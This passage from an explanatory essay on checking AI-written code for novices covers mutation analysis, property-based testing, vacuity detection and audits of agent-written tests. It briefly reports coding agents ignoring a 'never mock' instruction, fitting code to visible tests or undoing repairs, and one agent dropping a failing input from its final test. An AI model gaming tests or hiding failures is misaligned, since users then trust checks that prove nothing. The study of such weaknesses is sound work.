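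Having many tests does not guarantee that any will fail when code is deleted. Increment's *Testing beyond coverage* (2021), a magazine article by two of the researchers who worked on the replication, describes a function in a widely used Java library that makes room for new entries in a table. Although 925 tests run the function, calling it more than 11,000 times in total, none failed when the researchers deleted its contents.

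Betka and Wagner examined 25 pseudo-tested functions to find the causes. In eight cases, the tests had no assertions, so they would pass as long as nothing crashed. In three cases, the tests had good assertions but missed something, such as the header of a table whose rows they checked carefully. The other 14 functions did background work, such as writing log messages, that the tests were never meant to check.

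### Which gaps are worth fixing

To find out whether such gaps matter, Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested functions with the lead developers of three projects. The developers thought only 30 deserved more testing. They were willing to leave the rest because, for example, the code was trivial, rarely used, or only produced debugging messages. The researchers also told other projects about particular gaps. Developers accepted the improved tests the researchers had written, but those who received only a description of the problem didn't always act on it.

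Most pseudo-tested code in mature projects may be harmless, but the lead developers had information that a novice lacks. They knew what each function was for, and their software had been in use for years, so a missing feature would probably have led to complaints. A program that an AI delivered this morning has not had years of use to reveal what is missing. The secretary does know which features she asked for, though, so if the report names features instead of functions, she can decide which ones matter.

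Gaps in the tests are also quicker to fix now. The developers had to weigh an extra test against their own working hours, but an agent can write one in moments. If the agent also chooses the expected answer, though, the new test has the same weakness as any test whose answers come from the AI that wrote the program.

### Deleting one line at a time

A function can count as tested under extreme mutation even when no test checks some of its parts. Suppose the secretary also asks the AI to leave out blank entries, and it adds a line to `remove_repeats` that skips them. The demo fails if a tool deletes the whole function, so the function counts as tested. But the demo still passes if the tool deletes only the new line, because the demo list has no blank entries.

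Maton and colleagues measured how often this happens by deleting single statements, which are roughly single lines of code. Across their 27 projects, they found 722 statements that the tests ran but that could be deleted without making any test fail. Of these, 350 (48%) were in functions classed as properly tested by whole-function deletion. Such statements made up only about 1% of all the code, and ten projects had none.

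Maton and colleagues tested a function that converts a name into a code for how it sounds by applying a long series of letter replacements. They could delete 23 of its 63 statements, one at a time, without any test failing. A standard mutation tool tried only three changes to the function, because its default settings don't alter that type of replacement, and the tests caught two of them. Neither the standard tool nor deleting the whole function would have led a developer to most of these gaps in the tests.

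Maton and colleagues examined 92 of the unneeded statements in detail and found that 70 had no assertion that checked their effect. The results of this finer check can be harder for a novice to understand. The secretary can understand "we removed the part that skips blank entries" as easily as a report on a whole feature, but many single lines have no meaning that she would recognise. It is probably best to begin with whole features and use line-by-line deletion only for the ones that matter most.

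### Why a wrong program can get a perfect score

Mutation analysis measures how well the tests detect changes to the current program. If the program is wrong and the tests check for the same wrong answers, the score can still be perfect.

Suppose the AI delivers H2 with the secretary's demo as its only test. A tool could remove Dee from the stored list, change Ana to another name, or delete the contents of the function so that it returns nothing. The demo would fail each time, so it would score 3 out of 3. Extreme mutation would report that the function is properly tested. Both results would be accurate, but the program would still be useless for the club's real mailing list. The same thing happens if the AI misreads the request and writes tests that match its misreading.

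The early theory allowed for this. Budd and colleagues required the tests to compare the program with its intended behaviour, and even then they concluded only that a program which passes is either correct or "pathological". By pathological they meant that its author was not a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. That leaves out vacuous work, since H2 is nowhere near a correct program. Jia and Harman likewise say that a program which fails its tests must be fixed before the analysis begins, and they point out that someone still has to check the program's own output. (Researchers can apply mutation to a specification as well, by altering outputs and seeing whether it rejects them.)

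Another limitation of the extreme mutation tools is that they skip empty functions, which matters more for AI work than for human work. Niedermayr and colleagues skip functions with no statements, and Vera-Pérez and colleagues also skip those that only return a fixed basic value. This is sensible in established software, where deleting the contents of an empty function changes nothing and only produces an equivalent mutant. But most of the stubs that small models wrote in *Decalage* were empty functions, and an extreme mutation report would not mention them. A version for novices should list the skipped functions first, under a plain description such as "these parts contain no code".

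The secretary's [Eli, Eli, Fay] example avoids both problems because she worked out the answer herself. H2 and an empty function both fail it before anyone has made a mutant. Once the program passes examples like that, deleting features one at a time can show her which ones her examples never checked.

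## Theory: rules that every output must satisfy

The secretary could work out the answer for [Eli, Eli, Fay] in her head, but she would have to do the same for every further example. A rule such as "no name appears twice" applies to any list, so a computer can make up hundreds of lists and check the rule on each. Testers call such a rule a property, and the method property-based testing. The secretary no longer has to know the correct output for any list, but she does have to say what would make an output correct.

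### Generated inputs and small counterexamples

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method as a tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes each property as a short function that returns true or false. QuickCheck then tests the property on 100 random inputs, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones. If the property holds every time, the tool prints "OK" and the number of tests. If the property fails, the tool stops and prints the input that broke it, called a counterexample.

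One of their properties is that joining two lists and reversing the result should give the reverse of the second list followed by the reverse of the first. If the programmer mistakenly writes the two parts in the other order, QuickCheck might report the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after a single test. Anyone can check by hand that joining and reversing these lists gives [1, −2, 2], not the [2, 1, −2] that the mistaken rule requires.

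The reversing program in this example is correct, and the rule is wrong. A counterexample shows only that the program and the rule conflict. The errors Claessen and Hughes found were split roughly evenly between the generators, the rules and the programs, so a novice who sees a failure shouldn't assume the program is wrong.

Random counterexamples can be too long to understand. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck to look for a smaller input that still fails. Most later tools have this feature, called shrinking. In *Property-based testing in Python*, de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026) gave an addition program a bug that made it subtract whenever the first number was above 10,000, then tested the rule that x + y equals y + x. The tool Hypothesis reported x = 10001 and y = 1. A reader who sees 10001 can guess where the bug starts, which would be much harder with two random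 nine-digit numbers.

The smallest failing input can also mislead. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that shrinks a failing pair of numbers to (0, 0). The reader might conclude that every pair fails, when the bug appears only if the first number is 0.

### Three rules for the mailing list

The secretary might come up with these three rules:

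- P1: no name appears twice in the output.
- P2: every name in the output was in the input.
- P3: every name in the input is in the output.

In Python, with Hypothesis making up the lists, they look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

name = st.sampled_from(["Ana", "Ben", "Cho", "Dee", "Eli"])

@given(st.lists(name))
def test_rules(before):
    after = remove_repeats(before)
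    assert len(after) == len(set(after))     # P1
    assert all(n in before for n in after)   # P2
    assert all(n in after for n in before)   # P3
```

The lines that begin with `name` and `@given` form the generator, which builds lists of any length from five names. The table shows how several programs perform, including one that deletes every copy of a repeated name and one that sorts the cleaned list alphabetically.

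| Program | P1 | P2 | P3 | Smallest list that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real program | passes | passes | passes | none |
| H1, unchanged list | fails | passes | passes | [Ana, Ana] |
| H2, stored answer | passes | fails | fails | the empty list |
| H3, empty list | passes | passes | fails | [Ana] |
| Deletes every copy of a repeated name | passes | passes | fails | [Ana, Ana] |
| Sorts the cleaned list | passes | passes | passes | none |

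The last column is the most useful for a novice. "You gave it an empty list and it returned Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee" is enough to reject H2, and a reader can follow it without knowing how to program.

H3 satisfies P1 and P2 because both are rules about the names in the output, and its output has no names. Of the three rules, only P3 requires the program to return anything. Many other natural rules also allow a program to return nothing. One of the nine types of property that de Oliveira and colleagues describe is idempotence, meaning that doing the job twice gives the same result as doing it once. This rule suits the job, since cleaning a clean list should change nothing, but H1, H2 and H3 all satisfy it. They also satisfy the weakest of the nine types, which requires only that the program doesn't crash.

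The three rules reject all the vacuous programs but don't settle the order of the names. P2 and P3 determine which names appear, and P1 ensures that each appears once. The four names from the demo list can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and the rules accept all of them. If the secretary wants members listed by joining date, she needs a fourth rule, that names keep the order in which they first appeared. If she doesn't care about the order, leaving that rule out is correct, and the three rules then have an advantage over an ordinary assertion with one fixed answer, which would reject 23 acceptable lists.

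### When the generated inputs never test the rule

The result depends on the five names in the generator. With only the four demo names, H2 would never break P3, since its stored answer contains all four. It would still break P2, but only on lists that lack at least one of the four.

Drawing names from a pool of five works better than the more natural choice of making up each name from five random letters. Five letters allow 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, names. A list of twenty names contains 190 pairs, so only about one list in 62,500 would contain a repeat. H1 fails only on lists with repeats, so it would pass all three rules on a hundred of these twenty-name lists more than 99% of the time. With a pool of five names, every list of six or more must contain a repeat. Claessen and Hughes also had their generator draw names from a small set, because two random texts would almost never match.

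Rules that begin with "if" carry the same risk. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that inserts a number into a list, using the rule that if the list was in order before, it must be in order afterwards. QuickCheck discards any generated list that isn't in order and tries another. By default it gives up after 1,000 attempts, and might then report that it completed only 64 tests.

Passing a hundred tests can be weak evidence that a program works. When Claessen and Hughes had QuickCheck count the lengths of the 100 lists it used, 49 were empty and 32 had one element. Lists that short are always in order, but half of random two-element lists are not, and only one in 120 arrangements of five different numbers is. The condition that lists be in order therefore filtered out nearly all the lists that might have exposed a fault. In a larger case study, over 95% of the tests that met the condition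 were of one easy kind. Every property had passed QuickCheck's tests, a result Claessen and Hughes call "a false sense of security". After they wrote a special generator, the share of easy tests fell to between 20 and 25%.

Jeon's remedy for the release gate was to print how many checks ran beside how many should have run. That wouldn't expose this problem, because all hundred did run. The secretary needs a different count, such as "100 lists tested, of which 0 contained a repeated name". Tools can produce such counts, but someone has to ask for them. Goldstein and colleagues recommend that tools always report how many inputs they discarded, and note that the tool their interviewees used hides its output when tests succeed.

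She could also ask to see ten of the generated lists. In eight of the 30 interviews that Goldstein and colleagues held with experienced users, people mentioned this kind of inspection, and in seven they had planted bugs to see whether their properties caught them. But in 11 interviews, people admitted that they didn't think as hard as they should about whether a pass meant anything. One recalled a bug in published code that the tests missed because the generator never produced the case he had in mind.

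### Vacuity detection in chip design

Engineers who verify chips use model checking, an automatic method that decides whether a rule holds in every state a design can reach, rather than only for a sample of inputs. Even so, a rule such as "every request is granted" can pass vacuously, meaning it holds only because no request is ever made.

Beer and colleagues at IBM published a way to detect such passes in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi soon extended it to a richer class of rules. Unlike mutation analysis, which damages the program, this method damages the rule. The tool replaces "is granted" with an impossible event, so the rule now requires every request to lead to that event. Any design that receives a request will break the new rule. If the design still satisfies it, no request ever arrived and the original pass was vacuous.

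This works for the mailing list as well. P2 requires every name in the output to have been in the input. The secretary could ask the AI to test an absurd rule instead, such as that every name in the output is Napoleon. The real program breaks this rule but H3 satisfies it, which shows that H3's passing P2 was no evidence that it works. She needs no technical knowledge to think of an absurd rule, but she has to rely on the AI to run the test honestly.

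The IBM group's figure of about 20% suggests that vacuous passes were common enough in industry to be worth checking for. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, later reported that studies had found engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. It added that some definitions of vacuity make users wait a long time for results that don't interest them. Developers were similarly unconcerned about most of their pseudo-tested functions. Vacuity checks are nevertheless part of most industrial model-checking tools, according to *Timed vacuity*.

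The 20% figure comes from specialists who wrote rules for hardware in the 1990s, so the secretary can't use it to estimate how often her own rules will pass without testing anything. But it shows that people who write formal rules for a living regularly write empty ones and don't notice until a tool checks for them.

### Measuring what a set of rules excludes

A set of rules can be too strict or too lax. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a way to measure both, using soundness and completeness. He calls a specification sound if it never rejects a right output and complete if it rejects every wrong one. Barr and colleagues use the two terms the other way around for oracles.

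Both measures need a few inputs with outputs known to be right. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, a tool alters the right outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs

The secretary's demo can serve as the known example. The table shows five altered versions of its answer, [Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee].

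| Rules | Repeats left in | Empty list | Dee missing | Eli added | Order reversed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | rejected | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | 1 of 5 |
| P1 and P2 | rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected | accepted | 2 of 5 |
| P1, P2 and P3 | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted | 4 of 5 |
| All three and the order rule | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | 5 of 5 |

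This calculation doesn't involve the program, so it can be done before any program exists. It also avoids the worst weakness of the mutation score, which is that a program that does the wrong thing can get a perfect score. H2 can't influence the table, because the right answer came from the secretary.

The percentage still depends on which alterations the tool makes. Lahiri says they should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems, which is difficult. Some altered outputs may also be correct. If the secretary doesn't mind the order, the reversed list is correct, so the best possible score is 4 of 5 and the order rule makes the specification unsound.

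One of Lahiri's cases shows why a measurement is better than an expert's impression. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Its two rules were that every element of the result is in both lists and that the result contains no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty result satisfies both rules whatever the lists contain, so a program like H3 would meet the specification. The rules have the same form as P1 and P2, and the reviewers didn't notice that the counterpart of P3 was missing.

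An automatic completeness check found the gap. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it, so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the original rules accept the empty list, [2], [3] and [2, 3], while the repaired rules accept only 2 and 3 together. Across the evaluation, the automatic measures also found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human labelling had missed. These are small numbers from benchmark problems, and Lahiri is reporting on his own method, but anyone can check the empty-list example.

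### Questions that only the user can settle

Completeness depends on examples with correct answers, and only the user can say which answers are correct. Lahiri illustrates this with the same ambiguity as in the secretary's request. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], "remove duplicates" can mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4].

P1, P2 and P3 describe the reading that keeps one copy. Lahiri gives two rules for the other reading: every number in the result occurred exactly once in the input, and every number that occurred exactly once in the input is in the result. A program written for either reading passes its own rules on every list and fails the other's on any list with a repeated number. Both sets of rules are consistent, so testing cannot show which one the user wanted, and Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

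Lahiri's two rules also have a gap. They accept [1, 1, 3, 4], because 1 occurred only once in the input and neither rule limits how often it may occur in the result. The example is only an illustration, and a program that made this mistake would be unusual. But if an expert can leave out "no duplicates" when writing rules for removing duplicates, a novice is unlikely to get her own rules right on the first attempt.

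Examples help more than rules here, but only if they contain a repeated item, because the two readings give the same result for every other list. Lahiri's group built TiCoder, a tool that searches for inputs on which possible programs give different outputs and asks the user about those inputs.

### What a proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof shows that a rule holds for every input, while testing covers only a limited number of them. A program called a proof checker verifies every step of the argument that the rule can never fail. This removes the worry that the program generating test inputs missed one that breaks the rule, but it doesn't help if the rule itself allows wrong outputs.

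For example, it is easy to prove that H3 satisfies P1 and P2 for every possible list, and the checker would correctly accept this proof. Nearly all the accepted programs in Vempaty and colleagues' rerun similarly had valid proofs that established nothing about what the result had to be.

A proof therefore lets people examine the statement that the checker verified instead of the program. This is often easier, because the statement may be a few lines long when the program has thousands, and nobody has to read the proof. If P1, P2, P3 and the order rule were proved, the secretary would have no reason to read the code that removes repeats, but she would still have to trust that the formal statement means the same as her four sentences.

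Lahiri also describes checking the rules every time the program runs, an option between testing and proof. This may suit a novice best. Each time the secretary cleaned her list of four hundred names, the program could check P1, P2 and P3 on that list and report "400 entries in, 371 names out, none repeated, none added, none lost". H1, H2 and H3 would all fail on the club's own data. This needs no generator, so nobody has to wonder whether it produced the right cases. But a fault appears only when a real list triggers it, which could be months later.

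### How hard people find it to write rules

The evidence on whether people can write such rules comes from students and professionals who can program. *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2020) analysed three assignments at Brown University, a selective US university. Students had to write a function that decides whether another program's output is correct. Wrenn and colleagues broke each task into the rules that a good function must enforce, then tested every submission on outputs that each broke only one rule.

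| Task | Students | Working submissions | Missed at least one requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort people by age | Mostly first-semester | 202 | 50 (25%) |
| Match job candidates with companies | Mostly first-semester | 200 | 14 (7%) |
| Order items so that each follows those it depends on | Mixed years | 197 | 106 (54%) |

The matching task is encouraging for novices because most of the students could say what a correct match looks like, even though the course had not yet taught the techniques needed to write a matching program. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that people think more abstractly about a problem when they can't imagine how to solve it. The students did, however, have the text of a correct program to consult, which the secretary would not have.

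Wrenn and colleagues were less sure how to interpret the ordering task. Students did it in a week when they were trying out many courses, and writing the input generator seems to have taken most of their time. The researchers still conclude that students can write specifications.

For vacuous work, the kinds of mistakes students made matter more than the percentages. In the sorting task, 34 of the 50 faulty submissions did not check that the output contained the same people as the input. Students more often forgot to forbid new people (the equivalent of P2) than to forbid lost ones (P3). Wrenn and colleagues find this understandable, since an ordinary bug rarely invents new entries. But an AI's stored answer does invent them, so people's intuitions about what can go wrong may be a poor guide to AI work. In the ordering task, many students compared only the number of items. That check would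 pass H2 on any list of four different names, even if it returned Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee in place of four other members.

Experienced programmers also find writing these rules slow. Goldstein and colleagues interviewed developers at Jane Street, a financial technology company that uses property-based testing heavily. In 16 of the 30 interviews, people said that writing specifications slowed them down, and one thought the most common failure was "not knowing what properties to test". Another said that he could judge an example at a glance, but that turning the judgement into a rule was sometimes very difficult.

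These developers mostly avoided the difficulty by using the method where a rule was obvious. Their favourite rule, which came up in 17 interviews, was that the program must agree with another program they already trusted. De Oliveira and colleagues classified 367 tests from Python projects, and this type was the most common, at 30%. A novice who has a trusted program, such as the secretary's spreadsheet, can make the same comparison, but a novice without one has to use the kinds of rule that professionals find harder.

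Generators are also hard to write. Of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 37% concerned how to produce suitable inputs. A novice would almost certainly have to let an AI write the generator, and could then check it only by looking at some of the lists it produces.

Reading rules seems to be easier than writing them. In 18 of the Jane Street interviews, people valued properties when reviewing a colleague's work, because a property is usually much shorter than a file of examples. This suggests that a tool could propose rules for the user to approve. An older tool, Ghostwriter, does this by filling in fixed templates, but de Oliveira and colleagues found that it could fully produce only 37 of 203 tests that developers had written by hand. A language model isn't tied to templates and can suggest rules in plain words. But the secretary would still have to notice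 any missing rule, and a list with P1 and P2 but not P3 might look as complete to her as the "common elements" specification did to the expert reviewers.

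## Audits of tests, rules and mutants written by AI

A novice who finds rules hard to write can ask the AI to write the checks too, and several research groups have studied such checks. The largest studies count assertions in public code, which shows whether a test compares the output with anything. Finding out whether the test compares it with the right thing is harder, because someone has to plant faults in a program or get its maintainers to confirm real ones.

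### How many tests check a result

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, collected 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They extracted 86,156 changes to test files and used a program to search the added lines for assertions. A change counted as strong if an assertion in it compared a result with an expected value, or checked for a particular error, type or item. It counted as weak if it had no assertions, or only assertions that checked something like whether a result existed. By this measure, 80.2% of the changes were weak.

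If an agent edits only how an existing test prepares its data, the change counts as weak because the added lines contain no assertion, even though the test still ends with a good one. So the result doesn't mean that four out of five agent-written tests check nothing. Among newly created files, which avoid this problem, the share rated strong ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes that one agent. The data end in July 2025, and the models behind these agents have improved a lot since then.

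*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used the same public dataset and got a much milder result. It classed 14.3% of agents' assertions as weak, compared with 11.9% of people's. The two papers seem to disagree mainly because they count different things.

| | Banik and colleagues | Jhanglani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Changes to test files | Single assertions |
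| A test without assertions | Counts as weak | Drops out of the percentage |
| Code examined | Added lines, many languages | Whole files, Python only |
| "Is the result a list?" | Strong | Weak |
| Comparison with people | None | 24,941 files |
| Weak share for agents | 80.2% | 14.3% |

Suppose eight of ten new test files have no assertion and the other two have one strong assertion each. By the first method, 80% of the files would count as weak, and by the second, none would. The choice of method matters a great deal here because Jhanglani and colleagues found recognisable assertions in only 16% of the files written by agents and 7% of those written by people.

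Their program also classed Python's plain `assert`, the form used in the secretary's demo test, as "unknown". They concede that this invalidates a direct comparison between agents and people. The small difference they found is therefore poor evidence that agents test as well as people do. Banik and colleagues had no human group, so their paper can't settle the question either. Human-written tests also have many gaps, as the research on pseudo-tested code showed.

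A novice could still use a simpler count, such as "40 tests, of which 12 compare nothing with an expected answer". A high number of such tests is a reason to ask for better ones, but a count of zero is much less informative, because an assertion can be strong by these definitions and still useless. The "Is it a list?" test killed none of the three vacuous mailing-list programs, yet Banik and colleagues would class it as strong because it checks a type. An assertion that compares H2's stored answer with itself would also count as strong.

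Jhanglani and colleagues found one clear advantage for agents, which tried unusual inputs more often than people did. About 28% of the agents' files used zero as an input, compared with 11% of the people's, and 15% used an empty collection, compared with 8%. This habit is useful because an empty list is enough to expose H2. The paper also reports that neither people nor agents ever tested a negative number, but its search probably could not have found one. Python represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1, and the program was looking for a single constant, −1.

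### Tests that replace part of the program

In a test, a mock stands in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service. Programmers have good reasons to use mocks, such as to avoid charging a real credit card. But the test then checks only whether the program works with the mock. In the journal application that DAPLab described, a test that mocked the summary service would have passed despite the missing access key.

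Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects, including 48,563 made by agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The abstract doesn't say that the figure covers only commits that changed tests, which makes it sound larger than it is, since only 8% of all agent commits added mocks.

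Some of the gap comes from differences between projects. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the typical share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "fake" and "stub" in the names given to parts of the code. They checked 100 of the commits by hand, and 94 did add mocks. They did not judge whether any particular mock was a bad idea, which would take someone who knows the project.

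The secretary can use this without making that judgement by asking the AI which parts of her program the tests replaced with stand-ins. If the answer is "the email service", she knows no test has sent an email, and she can send one to herself.

She could also forbid mocks, but the agent may not obey. The browser-use project's instructions for Claude include "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits in the project that added mocks, and two of them didn't seem to fall under the exception.

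### Tests that require the wrong answer

Counting assertions and mocks can't show where a test's expected answer, or oracle, came from. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 AI tools for writing oracles and found that 75% show the model the program, while 30% supply a specification and 20% supply documentation. Seeing the program can lead the model to copy what the program does. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that AI-written oracles tend to capture a program's actual behaviour rather than its intended behaviour, although the tests had more potential to detect faults than those of EvoSuite, an older automatic tool.

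*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often this happens in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large, widely used Python projects. The researchers took 145 past pull requests and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could catch. They then gave the faulty code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which wrote a test for it. They ran each test on both the faulty program and the correct one.

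| On the faulty program | On the correct program | What the test does | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Requires the fault | 8.4% to 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Exposes the fault | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 41.4% to 69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Is wrong in some other way | 15.9% to 37.0% |

A novice has only the faulty program, so she sees only the first column. Across the three projects, about 23% of the tests that passed on the faulty program required the fault, and only about 12% of the tests that failed had exposed it, so she could learn little from either result. These rates would differ in ordinary work, because every program in the experiment had a fault that the professionals' tests had already missed.

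In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so ordinary calls to the function stopped with an error. The AI wrote a test that required the error. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the tests that required faulty behavior expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that exposed a fault.

A novice could therefore ask the AI to list the tests that have an error as the expected result, and to say what the user was trying to do in each. An error is reasonable if the secretary loads a photograph instead of a mailing list. If the list includes "cleaning a list of six names", she has found a problem. She would still need an expert to decide whether a more technical error is correct.

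Tests that require a fault also tend to stay in a project. The researchers replayed each project's later history and found that 83% to 91% of these tests still required their fault at the end. Most of the others dropped out only because someone had rewritten the faulty code. When someone fixes such a fault, the test fails on the corrected program, so a secretary who asked for the repair could conclude that it was wrong. An agent might undo the repair, since agents sometimes fit their code to the tests they can see.

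### AI-written properties

A model can write properties that are false or trivial. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) examined this problem when models were much weaker. One early tool, Proptest-AI, gives a model the documentation for a function and asks for up to five properties, then for tests of them. Its developers tried it on 40 functions from established Python libraries. With GPT-4, the best of the three models they used, 41.74% of the tests ran and passed. Most of the rest were probably broken or wrong about the function, since the libraries were mature. Some of the passing tests may have been trivial.

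Properties and examples find somewhat different bugs. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short programs with known bugs. Each kind found 11 of the bugs, and together they found 13. Properties were better at exposing programs that became too slow, while examples were better at catching bugs at particular boundary values. Before counting, the researchers removed properties that contradicted the specification and examples with wrong expected answers. The figures are therefore too optimistic for a novice, who would receive those faulty tests as well.

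*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough evaluation so far. It covers ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler Clang and cronie, which starts jobs on a computer at set times. The study's main tool, Agentic-PBT, instructs a coding agent to read the program and its documentation and to test only properties that the developers claim it has. The agent then runs its tests and revises any whose failure looks like a false alarm. With Claude Opus 5, this cost about $2.20 per feature tested.

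Trivial rules were rare. In a sample of 500 tests, only 1.5% mainly checked that the program didn't crash. About 54% checked a condition on a single result, and 41% compared the result with another run or another program. The property being tested came from documentation in 78% of the tests and from code in 14%. These shares are approximate because an AI assigned the labels, and a second AI that checked 100 of them agreed about the property's source only 75% of the time.

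A tool could show each rule next to the sentence it came from, so that the secretary could compare the two without reading any code and spot any rule with no source. But cronie has a manual that people have used and corrected for years, whereas her program has only the request she typed. If the AI also wrote the program's documentation, she would only be checking the AI's rules against the AI's own text.

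The tests found real bugs in all ten programs. If a user of the job scheduler cronie sets a job to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, it should never run on a Monday. In one test, cronie's list of upcoming runs included midnight on Monday. Another test found that the database ArangoDB returned no value when replacing a character in an empty text, instead of returning the empty text. ArangoDB's developers merged a fix the next day.

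Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of them, including 44 that other people had also reported, and had rejected only three. The rest were waiting for a reply. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. In the other 156 cases the program ran but gave a wrong result, so checking only that the program runs would have missed them.

The maintainers rejected few reports in large part because people had filtered them first. Before reporting anything, the researchers had an AI discard likely false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining case themselves. In a separate sample of 30 failures from Agentic-PBT's tests, the researchers judged only nine to be real bugs. For Proptest-AI, which doesn't run its own tests, they judged four of 30 to be real.

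A novice who gets the unfiltered failures can't assume that the program is at fault. That is probably more likely with a program an AI just wrote than with PostgreSQL, because the new program is likely to contain more bugs. She has a good chance of judging a failure correctly if the report gives a small example, as in the cronie case. She would have much more trouble if the failure depended on how a compiler rounds a memory address, as another of the bugs did.

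Naziri and colleagues also report that a documented property can be hard to check if the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. For example, cronie doesn't show whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. The agent got around this by filling a file with 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then adding the line. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting. This is clever, but a novice has no way of knowing whether such a test is valid.

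An agent can also stop testing the inputs that cause trouble. For one function in PyTorch, a library for machine learning, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the kind of input that had caused it. Someone who looked only at the final tests would miss the problem. The secretary should therefore ask which inputs the tests leave out, and why. She can understand and act on an answer such as "I excluded empty lists because the program failed on them."

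### Mutants written by AI

The changes that standard mutation tools make to code aren't aimed at any particular concern. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a concern stated in ordinary words, in this case privacy. A language model reads about an earlier privacy fault and writes mutants with similar faults. If the existing tests miss a mutant, the model writes a test that fails on the mutant and passes on the original code.

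The system went through 10,795 pieces of code in Meta's products and produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 ran no lines that the old tests hadn't already run, so a coverage report would have shown no gain from them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed in organised sessions. They judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy, but accepted many of the others because they were useful in different ways. All the reviewers had experience in testing. A novice would have struggled to decide which tests to keep, but could have written the concern, for example "I'm afraid that a member will disappear from the list".

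Some of the mutants introduced no bug. About a quarter of those that ran and passed the existing tests were identical to the original program. The researchers examined 381 others by hand and found that in 93 the model had only added a comment. One comment began "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated", but the code beneath it was unchanged. Reporting that the tests missed these mutants would be a false alarm, because they behave the same as the original. Removing comments before comparing each mutant with the original solved most of the problem.

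The secretary can protect herself by asking for one input on which the mutant and the original give different results. She can then check a claim such as "We made a version that loses the last member. It turns [Ana, Ben] into [Ana], and none of your tests failed."

Mutants are more useful when the model writing them is shown the existing tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five models a problem, a correct solution and a few tests, and asked for a subtly wrong program that would pass all of those tests. They then ran each program on a much larger hidden set of tests to check whether it was wrong. The table gives the share of attempts that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, for two standard collections of short programming problems.

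| How the mutant was made | HumanEval, 164 problems | MBPP, 378 problems |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| The model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Fixed rules, with the tool mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

These were short exercises, and the method needed both a correct solution and the hidden tests. The secretary has neither, but she could try a simpler version by asking an AI for a wrong program that still passes her demo, and for a list on which that program and the delivered one give different results. The AI might write a program that puts the cleaned list in alphabetical order. For [Dee, Ana, Dee], one program returns [Dee, Ana] and the other returns [Ana, Dee], and she knows which she wanted. Nobody seems to have tested this with novices.

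### Tests written to kill mutants

Once a tool has a list of surviving mutants, it can prompt a model to write tests that kill them. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one program for which AI-written tests ran every line but killed only 4% of the mutants. The researchers built a system that showed the model which mutants had survived and repeated this over several rounds. The resulting tests killed an average of about 89% of mutants across two collections of small Java programs.

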